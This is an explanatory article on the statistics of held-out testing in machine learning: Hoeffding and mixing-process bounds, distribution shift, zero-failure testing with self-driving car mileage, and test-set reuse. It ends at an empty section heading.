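# Held-out performance as evidence that training data represent long-run task behaviour

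## What a held-out test measures and what it is asked to show

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A model may sort photographs, estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. Before relying on a model, its developers usually test it on a held-out set, which is data they kept out of training and use only to measure how well the finished model does. A good held-out score is the usual evidence that a model has learned its data well. It is much weaker evidence that the data were a fair sample of how the task will behave over years of use, although many people also use it to support that conclusion.

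### Training, validation and test sets

An imaginary courier company wants to predict which parcels will arrive late. It has records of 10,000 deliveries from March to October, each with a description of the delivery (distance, weight, driver, day of the week) and its outcome, late or on time. The company's analysts shuffle the records and split them into three sets. The learning program uses a training set of 7,000 to adjust the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes. The analysts use a validation set of 1,500 to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller one. The remaining 1,500 form the test set, which is the held-out set in the strict sense because nobody consults it until the model is final.

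The analysts need fresh records at the end because a model that had memorised all 7,000 training outcomes would make no mistakes on them and might still be useless on the next parcel. Choosing between versions causes a milder form of the same problem, since the version with the best validation score was probably also somewhat lucky on the validation records. The model no longer changes by the time the analysts open the test set, so finding its error means estimating an ordinary average. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes this point when it contrasts test error with training error, which is generally a biased estimate of the model's error on new data.

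The average that the analysts want to know is the risk. They first choose a loss, a number for how bad each prediction is; here it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk is the model's average loss over a stated distribution of cases, meaning a full account of which cases occur and how often. For a model f, a loss ℓ, and a case with description X and outcome Y, the usual notation is

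R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has every case. The analysts compute the average loss on their 1,500 test records instead. If the model gets 45 of them wrong, its held-out error is 3 percent, and that is their estimate of the risk.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of how researchers reason from test scores, gives three conditions that are together enough to connect the estimate with the risk. The test data are independent of the model, so nobody has trained it on them; they are independent draws from one distribution; and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, statisticians can also put a confidence bound around the estimate, a margin that the estimate's error will seldom exceed.

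### Two claims that one score is made to carry

The analysts may conclude from the 3 percent that the model does well on data like these, and also that these data are like what the task will produce in the long run. The first conclusion is about the model and the sampling distribution, which is where the training and held-out data came from. The second is about how the sampling distribution compares with the target distribution, which covers the cases the model will meet over the whole period of use. Data are representative when the two distributions match closely enough for the decision at hand. Any difference between them is a distribution shift.

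Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard setting as a contract under which training and test examples share one distribution, and remarks that deployment often breaks it. Zhao then writes the risk in use as a sum:

risk on the target = risk on the source + the price of changing distributions.

The source is what the courier sampled. A held-out score estimates the first term on the right. Classical theory about test sets does not cover the second term, which can be zero, large, or even negative if the new cases are easier.

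A good held-out score also shows good performance on the target distribution when the people collecting the data draw cases from that distribution at random, because the sample is then representative by construction. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, calls this active data collection and contrasts it with passive collection, in which developers use whatever data a social system happens to produce. A film recommender, for example, has ratings mostly for films that an earlier recommender displayed. Even careful collection cannot make the sample fully representative of long-run use, because the target includes next year's cases, which nobody can sample today.

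### Why a random split cannot expose a shared gap

The courier's records stop in October. Shuffling them before the split gives every delivery the same probability of landing in the test set, so the training and test sets differ only by chance. Neither set contains a delivery through snow, so the model learns nothing about snow, and the mistakes it would make in snow don't affect its test score.

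A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a share p of the target consists of cases that the collection missed altogether. Then

risk on the target = (1 − p) × risk on the sampled kind of case + p × risk on the missed kind.

Suppose a third of the year's deliveries are made in winter, and the model's held-out error, measured only on records from March to October, is 3 percent. If the model also errs on 3 percent of winter deliveries, its error over the year is 3 percent. If it errs on 30 percent of them, its error over the year is 12 percent. The held-out score is the same in both cases because it includes no winter deliveries.

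More careful shuffling does not help. It makes the two sets more alike, which is useful for testing whether the model has memorised, but it also makes them more alike in what they lack. Collecting more data from the same months does not help either. With a million deliveries, the analysts would know almost exactly the error on deliveries like those sampled, but they would learn nothing more about snow.

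In this example anyone can see the gap from the calendar, but not from the score, and many gaps don't appear in any column of the records. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives two anecdotes about such gaps, without names or figures. In the first, a start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, and it would have scored well on a random split. In the second, developers trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car.

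Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two halves of a random split independent, since both come from the same dataset. They class testing on the held-out half as internal validation, which estimates performance in the population the development data came from. External validation tests the model on a different sample, which may come from a similar population or a quite different one.

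A shared gap is a separate problem from leakage, in which the test set contains near-copies of training cases. If the courier removed all leakage from its test set, the set would still contain no snowy days. Leakage undermines even the modest conclusion about performance on similar data. In the extreme case, the test set duplicates the training set. More commonly, analysts shuffle a series of daily figures, so the model can predict Tuesday's figure from Monday's and Wednesday's. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that critics call this *time-traveling*. A model that fills in missing days may fairly use the days on either side, but a forecaster predicting Tuesday's figure never has Wednesday's.

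### Refuting is easier than confirming

Suppose the company uses the model unchanged for the next year and it gets 12 percent of that year's deliveries wrong. If the old records had been representative of that year, the error should have been near 3 percent. This one result is enough to show that they were not representative, at least for this model and this loss, provided that the new sample is large enough to rule out chance, the company still records lateness the same way, and the original 3 percent was measured properly, without leakage.

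The original 3 percent is no such evidence in the other direction. The analysts would have seen it whether winter was like the rest of the year or a disaster, and an observation equally probable under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either.

Good results on later data are stronger evidence, because the model could have done badly on them. They support the model only for the period they cover, and its performance after that remains an open question. They are also better evidence about the model than about the data, since a model may keep its score through a shift that doesn't affect its weak points. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and conclude that a model "can never be proven to be always valid".

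A model that predicts thousands of unseen cases has probably found a real regularity, but its held-out score doesn't show that the regularity will last. Real regularities tend to last, but whether a particular one will has to be judged from knowledge of the subject. We expect the relation between a pendulum's length and its swing to hold in the future because of what we know about pendulums, and a train-test split adds nothing to that knowledge. Nickel makes the general point that train-test evaluation infers a model's error rather than measuring it, and that nobody can use the method to check its own assumptions without circular reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise say that the assumption of independent draws from one distribution "is not directly testable".

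### Words for processes in time

Whether recorded data represent future behaviour depends on the process that generated them, and a few terms from probability theory help explain how.

Independent draws are cases sampled separately from one fixed distribution, so that none carries information about another. For example, throwing a six with a die does not change the odds for the next throw. Noon temperatures on successive days are not independent, because a hot Monday makes a hot Tuesday more likely.

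A stationary process is one whose statistical behaviour does not depend on when observation starts. Radio static is close to stationary, since a minute of it at breakfast has the same statistics as a minute at midnight. Street noise outside a school is not stationary over the day. The successive values of a stationary process need not be independent, and each can depend heavily on the one before.

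In an ergodic process, averages along one long record settle to the same values on almost every record. A stationary process need not be ergodic. Suppose half of a factory's bathroom scales read one kilogram too heavy and half read one kilogram too light, with a little random variation each morning. A buyer doesn't know which kind they have. If their weight is steady, the readings are stationary, because their statistical properties are the same every morning. But one buyer's average error settles at plus one kilogram and another's at minus one, while the average over all the factory's scales is zero. No buyer can learn about the other kind of scale by weighing themselves for longer. If every scale had the same fault, one buyer's long record would be enough to learn about all of them.

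Ergodicity concerns records that grow without limit, but real records are finite and may cover only one regime. A regime is a period or a region of states in which a process follows one stable pattern, and the process may leave it. For example, traffic on a road is in one regime while a nearby bridge is closed and in another after the bridge reopens. A commuter who keeps a diary only during the closure may predict each morning's journey very well but have no record of ordinary traffic.

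Long-run behaviour is how the task environment behaves over a period much longer than the record used for training and testing. Three months of a family's receipts are a poor guide to its spending over thirty years, during which its members may change jobs, have children and move house. The term also covers the behaviour of a model run forward step by step, with each output used as the next input. Small errors can add up over such a run, just as someone who misjudges the length of their pace by one percent will be off by a few centimetres when pacing out a room and by ten metres over a kilometre.

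### Three kinds of distribution shift

Each case pairs an input x, such as the description of a delivery, with an outcome y. Changes in the distribution of these pairs are usually classified by which part changes and which stays the same. The examples come from Dive into Deep Learning.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | How often each input occurs | The chance of each outcome, given the input | A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them |
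| Changed outcome rates (label shift) | How often each outcome occurs | The inputs that go with each outcome | A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | The chance of each outcome, given the input | Often the inputs themselves | The usual name for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another |

The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes treat change over time as largely a separate property, not a fourth kind of shift. Any of the three kinds in the table can happen over months or years, and real changes also combine them.

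Which row applies can depend on what the developers chose to record. If the courier's records include the weather, snow is a changed input, because the training data contain no snow but its effect on vans is the same as before. If the records omit the weather, January deliveries look the same as October ones with the same distance, weight and driver, but arrive late more often. Analysts would see this as a changed relation between the recorded inputs and lateness, even though snow affects vans as it always has.

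A change in the inputs can be detected before any outcome is known, but a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes may not be. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every future cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect that change from the pictures alone. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of guarantees for deployed systems, notes that when the input distribution stays the same, comparing old and new inputs also gives no signal for correcting the model. The company therefore has to wait for the parcels to arrive before it can detect or correct such a change.

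Theoretical evidence on how well data represent long-run behaviour includes theorems on what a held-out score guarantees under stated conditions, proofs that there are errors no method can rule out, and a philosophical argument that nobody can sample complex processes representatively. Empirical evidence comes from experiments on simulated systems whose long-run behaviour researchers know, tests of weather and climate models on events absent from their training data, and records of models in use. Developers can also gather their own evidence, for example by splitting data by date instead of at random.

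## The guarantee when test cases are independent draws

The courier's held-out error of 3 percent came from 1,500 test records. A different random 1,500 from the same months would have given a slightly different figure, so the analysts need to know how far the risk might be from 3 percent. For independent draws, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits that distance.

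### Hoeffding's inequality

Let n be the number of test cases, R the model's risk and R̂ its held-out error, and let the loss on each case lie between 0 and 1. *AutoSpec* (2024), a paper on generating specifications for neural networks, gives the inequality in its usual two-sided form. For any margin ε,

Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the held-out error misses the risk by ε or more, in either direction. The right side shrinks quickly as n grows. To turn this into a margin, the analysts decide how often they can tolerate a miss, call that probability δ, set the right side equal to δ and solve for ε:

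ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test cases and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is √(ln(40)/20,000), or about 0.0136, so the held-out error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the risk. The 95 percent confidence means that if many teams each drew their own 10,000 cases, at least 95 percent of them would get a held-out error within this margin.

The courier has only 1,500 test cases, so its margin is 3.5 points and the risk could be as high as 6.5 percent. *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) solves the same inequality for the number of cases, which is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). A margin of one point requires about 18,400 cases, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires 1.84 million.

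The proof is short. It starts from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Write Z for the loss on one case. The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λS), where S is the sum of the differences Z − R over all n cases and λ is any positive number. Because the cases are independent, the average of exp(λS) is a product of n separate averages, one for each case. Hoeffding's lemma then caps each of these at exp(λ²/8), whatever the distribution of the losses. Together these steps give

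Pr(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) × exp(nλ²/8),

and the choice λ = 4ε makes the right side as small as possible, namely exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers misses in the other direction, which accounts for the factor of 2.

The middle step requires independence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the average of dependent variables may never converge to the expected value, so without independence the result itself can fail, not just its proof. If a test set consists of 10,000 copies of one parcel, the held-out error is either 0 or 100 percent, and adding copies does not improve the estimate. If it consists of 1,000 parcels with ten copies of each, the file still contains 10,000 rows, but the analysts have only 1,000 independent cases and a margin of 4.3 points. Records from one continuing process, such as a year of daily demand, fall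 between identical copies and independent draws, and need a different theory.

Hoeffding's margin is also cautious, because it has to be wide enough for a model that is wrong half the time, whose score varies most from sample to sample. The score of a model that is wrong 3 percent of the time varies much less. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, compares Hoeffding's bound with a Bernstein-type bound, which uses the variance seen in the test losses. For the courier, Hoeffding's one-sided upper bound on the risk is 6.2 percent, and the Bernstein-type bound that Gorriz uses is 4.2 percent.

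### Why the model and the training set don't matter

The margin depends only on n and δ, so it is the same for a model with ten adjustable numbers as for one with a trillion. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the reason in its proof of the held-out bound. Once the model is fixed, however it was trained, its errors on independent draws are themselves independent, like tosses of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R.

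The guarantee holds however bad the training data are. Suppose the courier bought its model from a foreign firm that trained it on a small, badly labelled set of records. The model would probably have a high risk. But if the courier tested it on 10,000 of its own deliveries, picked at random from the complete list, the held-out error would still be within 1.4 points of the model's risk on deliveries from that list.

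The remaining assumption is that the test cases come from one distribution, independently of one another and of the model. Nickel considers the method valuable because it makes assumptions only about data collection, so a developer can use the test to check any other assumption built into the model.

The same margin does not apply to the training error, because the learning program chose the model to fit those cases. Gorriz gives a separate, wider bound for fitting and testing on the same sample. Cross-validation, in which analysts divide the data into parts and use each part in turn as the test set, is an intermediate case. The models' training data overlap, so their scores are not independent, and Gorriz shows that dividing the data into more parts does not necessarily yield more evidence.

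### When the model makes no mistakes

Developers of safety-critical systems often want to show that a failure is very rare, and their test may contain no failures. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a looser bound than necessary. After 3,000 cases without a failure, it guarantees only that the failure rate is below 2.2 percent.

A direct calculation does much better. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent, since with any higher rate a clean record would have been an even rarer piece of luck. Because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, the limit is close to

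3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 test cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1 percent, so the result is compatible with a system that never fails and with one that fails once in a thousand cases. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer needs about three million cases without a failure. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) derives a general bound that behaves the same way. When the observed error is zero, its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the classic Hoeffding bound.

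One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer aiming for a failure rate of one in a million who sees a single failure therefore needs about 4.7 million cases instead of 3 million.

### From one step to a thousand

A failure rate of 0.1 percent sounds low, but many systems act over and over. Imagine that the courier's sorting machine makes 1,000 decisions in a shift and that any wrong one can jam the belt. If each decision fails with probability 0.001, independently of the rest, the machine gets through a whole shift with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one jam is

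1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A test of 3,000 clean decisions cannot exclude this. For a 95 percent chance of a clean shift, the machine must fail on no more than about one in 20,000 decisions, and its developers would need about 58,000 clean test decisions to establish that.

The 63 percent figure depends on the further assumption that steps fail independently of one another. At the same average failure rate of 0.1 percent per step, the failures might all fall in one shift out of a thousand, in which every decision goes wrong. The chance of a jam in a given shift would then be only 0.1 percent. The failures might also be spread evenly, one to each shift, and then every shift would have a jam.

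Developers can avoid the problem by treating each whole shift as one test case. Fifty-nine independently sampled shifts without a jam are enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of shifts have a jam, however failures cluster within a shift. This takes about as many decisions as before and requires independence only between shifts. Testing ten-year runs this way would still take a long time, because each test case would last ten years.

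### Self-driving cars, 2016 to 2026

The best-known use of the zero-failure calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock that the research organisation RAND published in 2016. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

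That easier case assumed a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. They concluded that developers could not establish safety against fatal crashes by test-driving alone, although a few million miles might be enough for injuries and for crashes in general.

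Driverless cars have since covered about that mileage, mostly with paying passengers. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in the first half of July.

Waymo's miles do not complete the proof that Kalra and Paddock described, because they were not free of deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In one, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The Waymo may well have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the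 required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death in August, in Dallas, which is not among the cities in Waymo's published comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it publishes no separate fatality rate.

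Data on more common events are now ample, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, against 0.21. Outside researchers also found a lower crash rate, though they used a different measure and the difference was smaller. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. This estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The results varied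 by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

These miles may not be independent draws. In a discussion among safety engineers quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's argument and states its premise that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's figures, however, pool every software version since its driverless service began. Cars in one fleet also share software and can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A million miles driven by a thousand such cars on the same day are weaker evidence about this kind of failure than a million independent miles would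 be.

The public record is also selective. Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the Chinese government releases no crash data to compare with that mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, notes that crash rates are available only for operators that publish their mileage. Waymo's figures are strong evidence about Waymo but provide little evidence about driverless cars in general.

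### One test set, many models

Hoeffding's margin applies to a single model chosen before anyone looks at the test set. In practice, a team tests a model, sees the score, changes something and tests again. Thousands of teams may do this with the same public test set.

Testing many models widens the margin only a little if the team fixes all of them in advance. For k models, ln(2k/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) in the formula, which makes the margin wide enough to hold for all of them at once. With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million.

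The guarantee can fail when earlier scores influence later models. Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about the subject fills in 1,000 answer sheets by coin toss and submits them to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet gets roughly half the answers right. The analyst reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which brings the sheets above 50 percent on this test set by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The analyst then submits a final sheet with the majority answer to each question. The small advantages add up, and this sheet gets about 60 percent right. On new questions, tossing coins and taking the majority answer would be right 50 percent of the time. The ten-point gap is far outside the margin for a thousand models fixed in advance, because the analyst used the scores to learn about the test answers.

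*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that ordinary-looking analysis can have the same effect. They simulated data in which the inputs had no relation to the outcome, and let an analyst keep only the inputs that seemed to predict it in both the training and the held-out set. The resulting classifier scored above 60 percent on the held-out set, although no classifier could average better than 50 percent on new data.

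Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. For each model, it compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such disagreements. In the same simulation, this kept the reported score near the true 50 percent. The method allows very many queries, provided that only a limited number reveal overfitting.

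Later studies found much less damage from ordinary reuse of held-out data than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one held-out set throughout the competition, while the organisers keep a second set for the final ranking. If entrants had adapted to the first set, their scores should have dropped on the second, but the study found little evidence of a substantial drop. When other researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, scores did fall, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. This suggests that the fall came more from a difference between the photographs than from reuse.

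Competitors usually try to build a better model, and unlike the coin-tossing analyst they don't use the scores to work out the answers. Their models also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand entries give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. This is reassuring when the test set is large and the teams are honest, but less so when the test set is small, because chance affects scores more, or when a prize or a sale depends on the score.

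### The distribution in the bound

In Hoeffding's inequality, R is the average loss over the distribution that supplied the test cases. For the courier, that distribution is deliveries from March to October. A larger test set would narrow the margin around R but would still not cover winter. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) states that, to forecast future error, the observations must come from a stationary distribution whose mean is the future error rate.

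The condition can also be used to detect a change in risk, and the paper proposes using it this way to detect changes of regime in financial markets. If the courier draws 1,500 deliveries at random from the following year and finds an error of 12 percent, the margin of 3.5 points puts that year's risk above 8.5 percent. The old test put the risk below 6.5 percent. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. If both hold, the two batches cannot have the same risk.

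Waymo's record covers only the conditions in which its cars have driven. The company notes that its cities get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own miles nor the human miles used for comparison include driving in snow. Its published rates also exclude freeways. Another 271 million miles on the same streets would narrow the confidence intervals there, but the crash rate in snow would remain unmeasured.

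## The guarantee when the data come from one continuing process

Many test sets are one stretch of a single record. For example, a grid operator testing a demand forecaster has the hourly history of one grid, where each hour resembles the hour before. These data still give information about the model's risk, but 10,000 rows give less than 10,000 independent draws would, and sometimes far less.

### Why neighbouring observations count for less

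Suppose a model predicts the output of a wind farm every minute and does badly for an hour or two whenever the wind turns gusty. A large loss in one minute is then likely to be followed by another in the next. If losses one minute apart have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further minute, then losses k minutes apart have correlation ρᵏ.

If the n losses were independent, each with variance σ², their average would have variance σ²/n. When they are correlated, every pair of losses adds something to that variance. In a long record nearly every loss has one partner k minutes earlier and one k minutes later, so the variance of the average is about

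(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

An average of fewer, independent losses would have the same variance. Their number is the effective sample size:

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

For 10,000 minutes (about a week) and ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size is 10,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 50. Hoeffding's margin is 19 percentage points for 50 independent cases and 1.4 points for 10,000.

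The operator needs to record for a longer period, because recording more often does not help. If the operator keeps only every tenth minute, the correlation between neighbouring rows drops to 0.904, and the remaining 1,000 rows still have an effective size of 50.

The formula also takes ρ as known. Analysts usually estimate it from the record, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the process changes over periods longer than the record.

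### A process with two regimes

A hypothetical process is in regime A on the day recording starts, and each day it switches to the other regime with probability 1/1000. A model trained on data from A is right on 98 percent of days in A and 60 percent of days in B, and its errors within a regime are independent from day to day.

The developers have a record of 500 days. The probability that it contains no switch is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. In that case, every training and test day comes from A, however the developers split the record, and the model scores about 98 percent on the test days. But in the long run half the days fall in each regime, so the model's accuracy averages 79 percent.

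Correcting for correlation would not reveal the problem. In a record that never leaves A, the model's errors show no correlation, so the estimate of ρ is near zero and the effective sample size appears to be the full 500. Over the whole history of the process, the errors are correlated because an error today is a sign of regime B, which usually lasts for years, but this correlation becomes visible only after a switch.

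The developers need about 3,000 days of data, just over eight years, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing B. They need even longer to learn how much of the time B takes up. Suppose they want to be 95 percent confident that the long-run error is no more than 10 points above the error they measure. By the usual normal approximation, they would need about 45 days drawn independently from the whole history of the process. If the days were consecutive, they would need roughly 27 years.

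The score of 98 percent is still a good forecast for the near future. If the record ends in A, the probability that the process is in A again d days later is (1 + 0.998ᵈ)/2. The model's expected accuracy is therefore 98 percent the next day, 88 percent one year later and 79 percent ten years later.

### Mixing and the block method

Most of the theory for dependent data assumes that the process is stationary and mixing. Mixing means that dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows, at a rate that can be bounded. A common measure of this dependence is the β-mixing coefficient. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (Lunde and Shalizi, 2017) defines it by comparing two joint distributions of the process up to today and the process from k days ahead onwards. The first is the true joint distribution. The second keeps the distribution of each part but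 treats the two parts as independent. The coefficient β(k) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, and the process is β-mixing if β(k) falls to zero as k grows.

If a coin toss chooses the starting regime, the two-regime process is stationary. The mixing coefficient β(k) for the sequence of regimes is then 0.998ᵏ/2, which takes more than five years to fall to 0.01.

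Mixing allows a block method, published by the statistician Bin Yu in 1994, to recover something like independent cases. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, use a version that splits the record into d series, each made up of days spaced d apart. The first series contains days 1, 1 + d, 1 + 2d and so on, and the second contains days 2, 2 + d, 2 + 2d and so on. Neighbouring cases within each series are far enough apart to be nearly independent, so an argument like Hoeffding's applies. However, each series has only n/d cases.

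One lemma in their proof applies directly to a held-out test of a model fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R − R̂ ≤ φ(d) + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n).

φ(d) limits how far the expected loss can fall below the risk, given everything that happened up to d days earlier. A larger d makes φ(d) smaller but the square root larger. Under geometric mixing, where φ(d) shrinks like e^(−d/τ) for some time τ, Abélès and colleagues find that the record is worth about n/τ independent cases, up to logarithmic factors. Under algebraic mixing, where φ(d) shrinks only like a power of d, the margin shrinks more slowly as data are added. For example, if φ(d) shrinks like 1/d, halving the margin takes eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed with independent cases.

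In the two-regime example, φ(d) is 0.19 × 0.998ᵈ, which gives a τ of about 500 days, the length of the whole record. With d = 1, the best choice for this record, the long-run error is bounded at 30 points above the measured 2 percent. The true long-run error is 21 percent, so the bound holds. But 19 of the 30 points come from φ, which the developers could calculate only if they already knew about regime B and how badly the model does there. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 2,900 years of data under this formula, about a hundred times the 27 years given by a calculation tailored to this process.

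Lunde and Shalizi object that these bounds are often extremely conservative, because they hold for very wide ranges of processes, and that they contain mixing coefficients that are typically unknown, though not impossible to estimate. They propose a bootstrap instead. It draws contiguous blocks from the record at random, joins them into artificial training and test records, refits the model many times and measures how much worse it does on the artificial test records. The resulting margin is tailored to the data and easy to calculate, but it is valid only in the limit of long records and only if dependence fades fast enough. The two-regime process meets that condition on dependence, but a 500-day record from A yields only blocks from A, so the bootstrap would put the error close to 2 percent.

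Developers also cannot settle the matter by testing whether their data are mixing. Ryabko (2019) points out in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* that nobody can verify a mixing assumption against a general alternative such as stationarity, and that the assumption is hard to judge from data even informally.

### Bounds for series that are neither stationary nor mixing

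Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, make neither assumption. They note that even a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, is not stationary unless its starting state is drawn from its long-run proportions. The two-regime process that always starts in A is therefore not stationary.

Their bound concerns the expected loss on the next day, given the particular record that the developers have seen. For one fixed model, T equally weighted days and losses between 0 and 1, it reduces to this: with probability at least 1 − δ,

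expected loss on the next day ≤ average loss in the record + discrepancy + √(2 ln(1/δ)/T).

For 500 days and 95 percent confidence, the last term is 11 points. It needs no mixing assumption because the proof compares each day's actual loss with the loss expected given all the earlier days. These differences average out to zero given the past, so they tend to cancel over time however strongly the days depend on one another. If the developers choose from a class of models, the last term grows with the richness of the class.

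The comparison leaves open whether the losses to expect in the future resemble those that were to be expected in the past. The discrepancy measures exactly this. For one model it is

E[loss on the next day, given the record] − the average over days t of E[loss on day t, given the days before t].

For a class of models, Kuznetsov and Mohri define the discrepancy as the largest value that any model in the class gives. It is zero when the data are independent draws from one distribution. In general, it may not shrink as the record grows, so the bound may stay above the error in the record however much data is added. The discrepancy plays the same role as the term for changing distributions in Zhao's sum.

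Suppose again that every recorded day is in A. The discrepancy for tomorrow is zero, because tomorrow follows a day in A just as every recorded day did. The bound also applies to later targets, with a discrepancy of about 10 points for a day one year ahead and 19 points for the long-run average. A model equally accurate in both regimes would have no discrepancy at any distance, because the discrepancy includes only changes that affect the loss.

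Kuznetsov and Mohri say plainly that nobody can estimate the discrepancy without a further assumption, because the next day is not in the data. They assume that the distribution changes little from day to day on average, so that the last s days resemble the next one. The discrepancy is then at most the sum of two gaps:

- the gap between the whole record and its last s days, which the developers can estimate from the data;
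- the gap between the last s days and the day to come, which they have to assume is small.

In the two-regime example, the last 50 days look just like the other 450, so the estimated gap is close to zero. That estimate is right for tomorrow, but for the long-run average, all 19 points are in the gap that the developers assumed to be small.

Kuznetsov and Mohri also show that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, citing a 1996 result by Barve and Long on independent cases whose distribution drifts. If the distribution can move by γ at each step, the learner's error has a lower bound that grows with the cube root of γ.

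A guarantee that covers only the held-out stretch needs much weaker assumptions. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* (Aubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose between models of a person learning a task. Such data are neither stationary nor independent, because the person improves with practice. Researchers fit each candidate model to the early choices and keep the one that gives the later choices the highest probability. The theorem shows that the selected model does nearly as well as the best candidate, with an extra error proportional to (ln m + ln k)/m for m held-out choices and k candidates. It requires neither stationarity nor mixing, but it bounds only the average error over those m choices, not the error in predicting the person's behaviour afterwards.

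### Convergence without a rate

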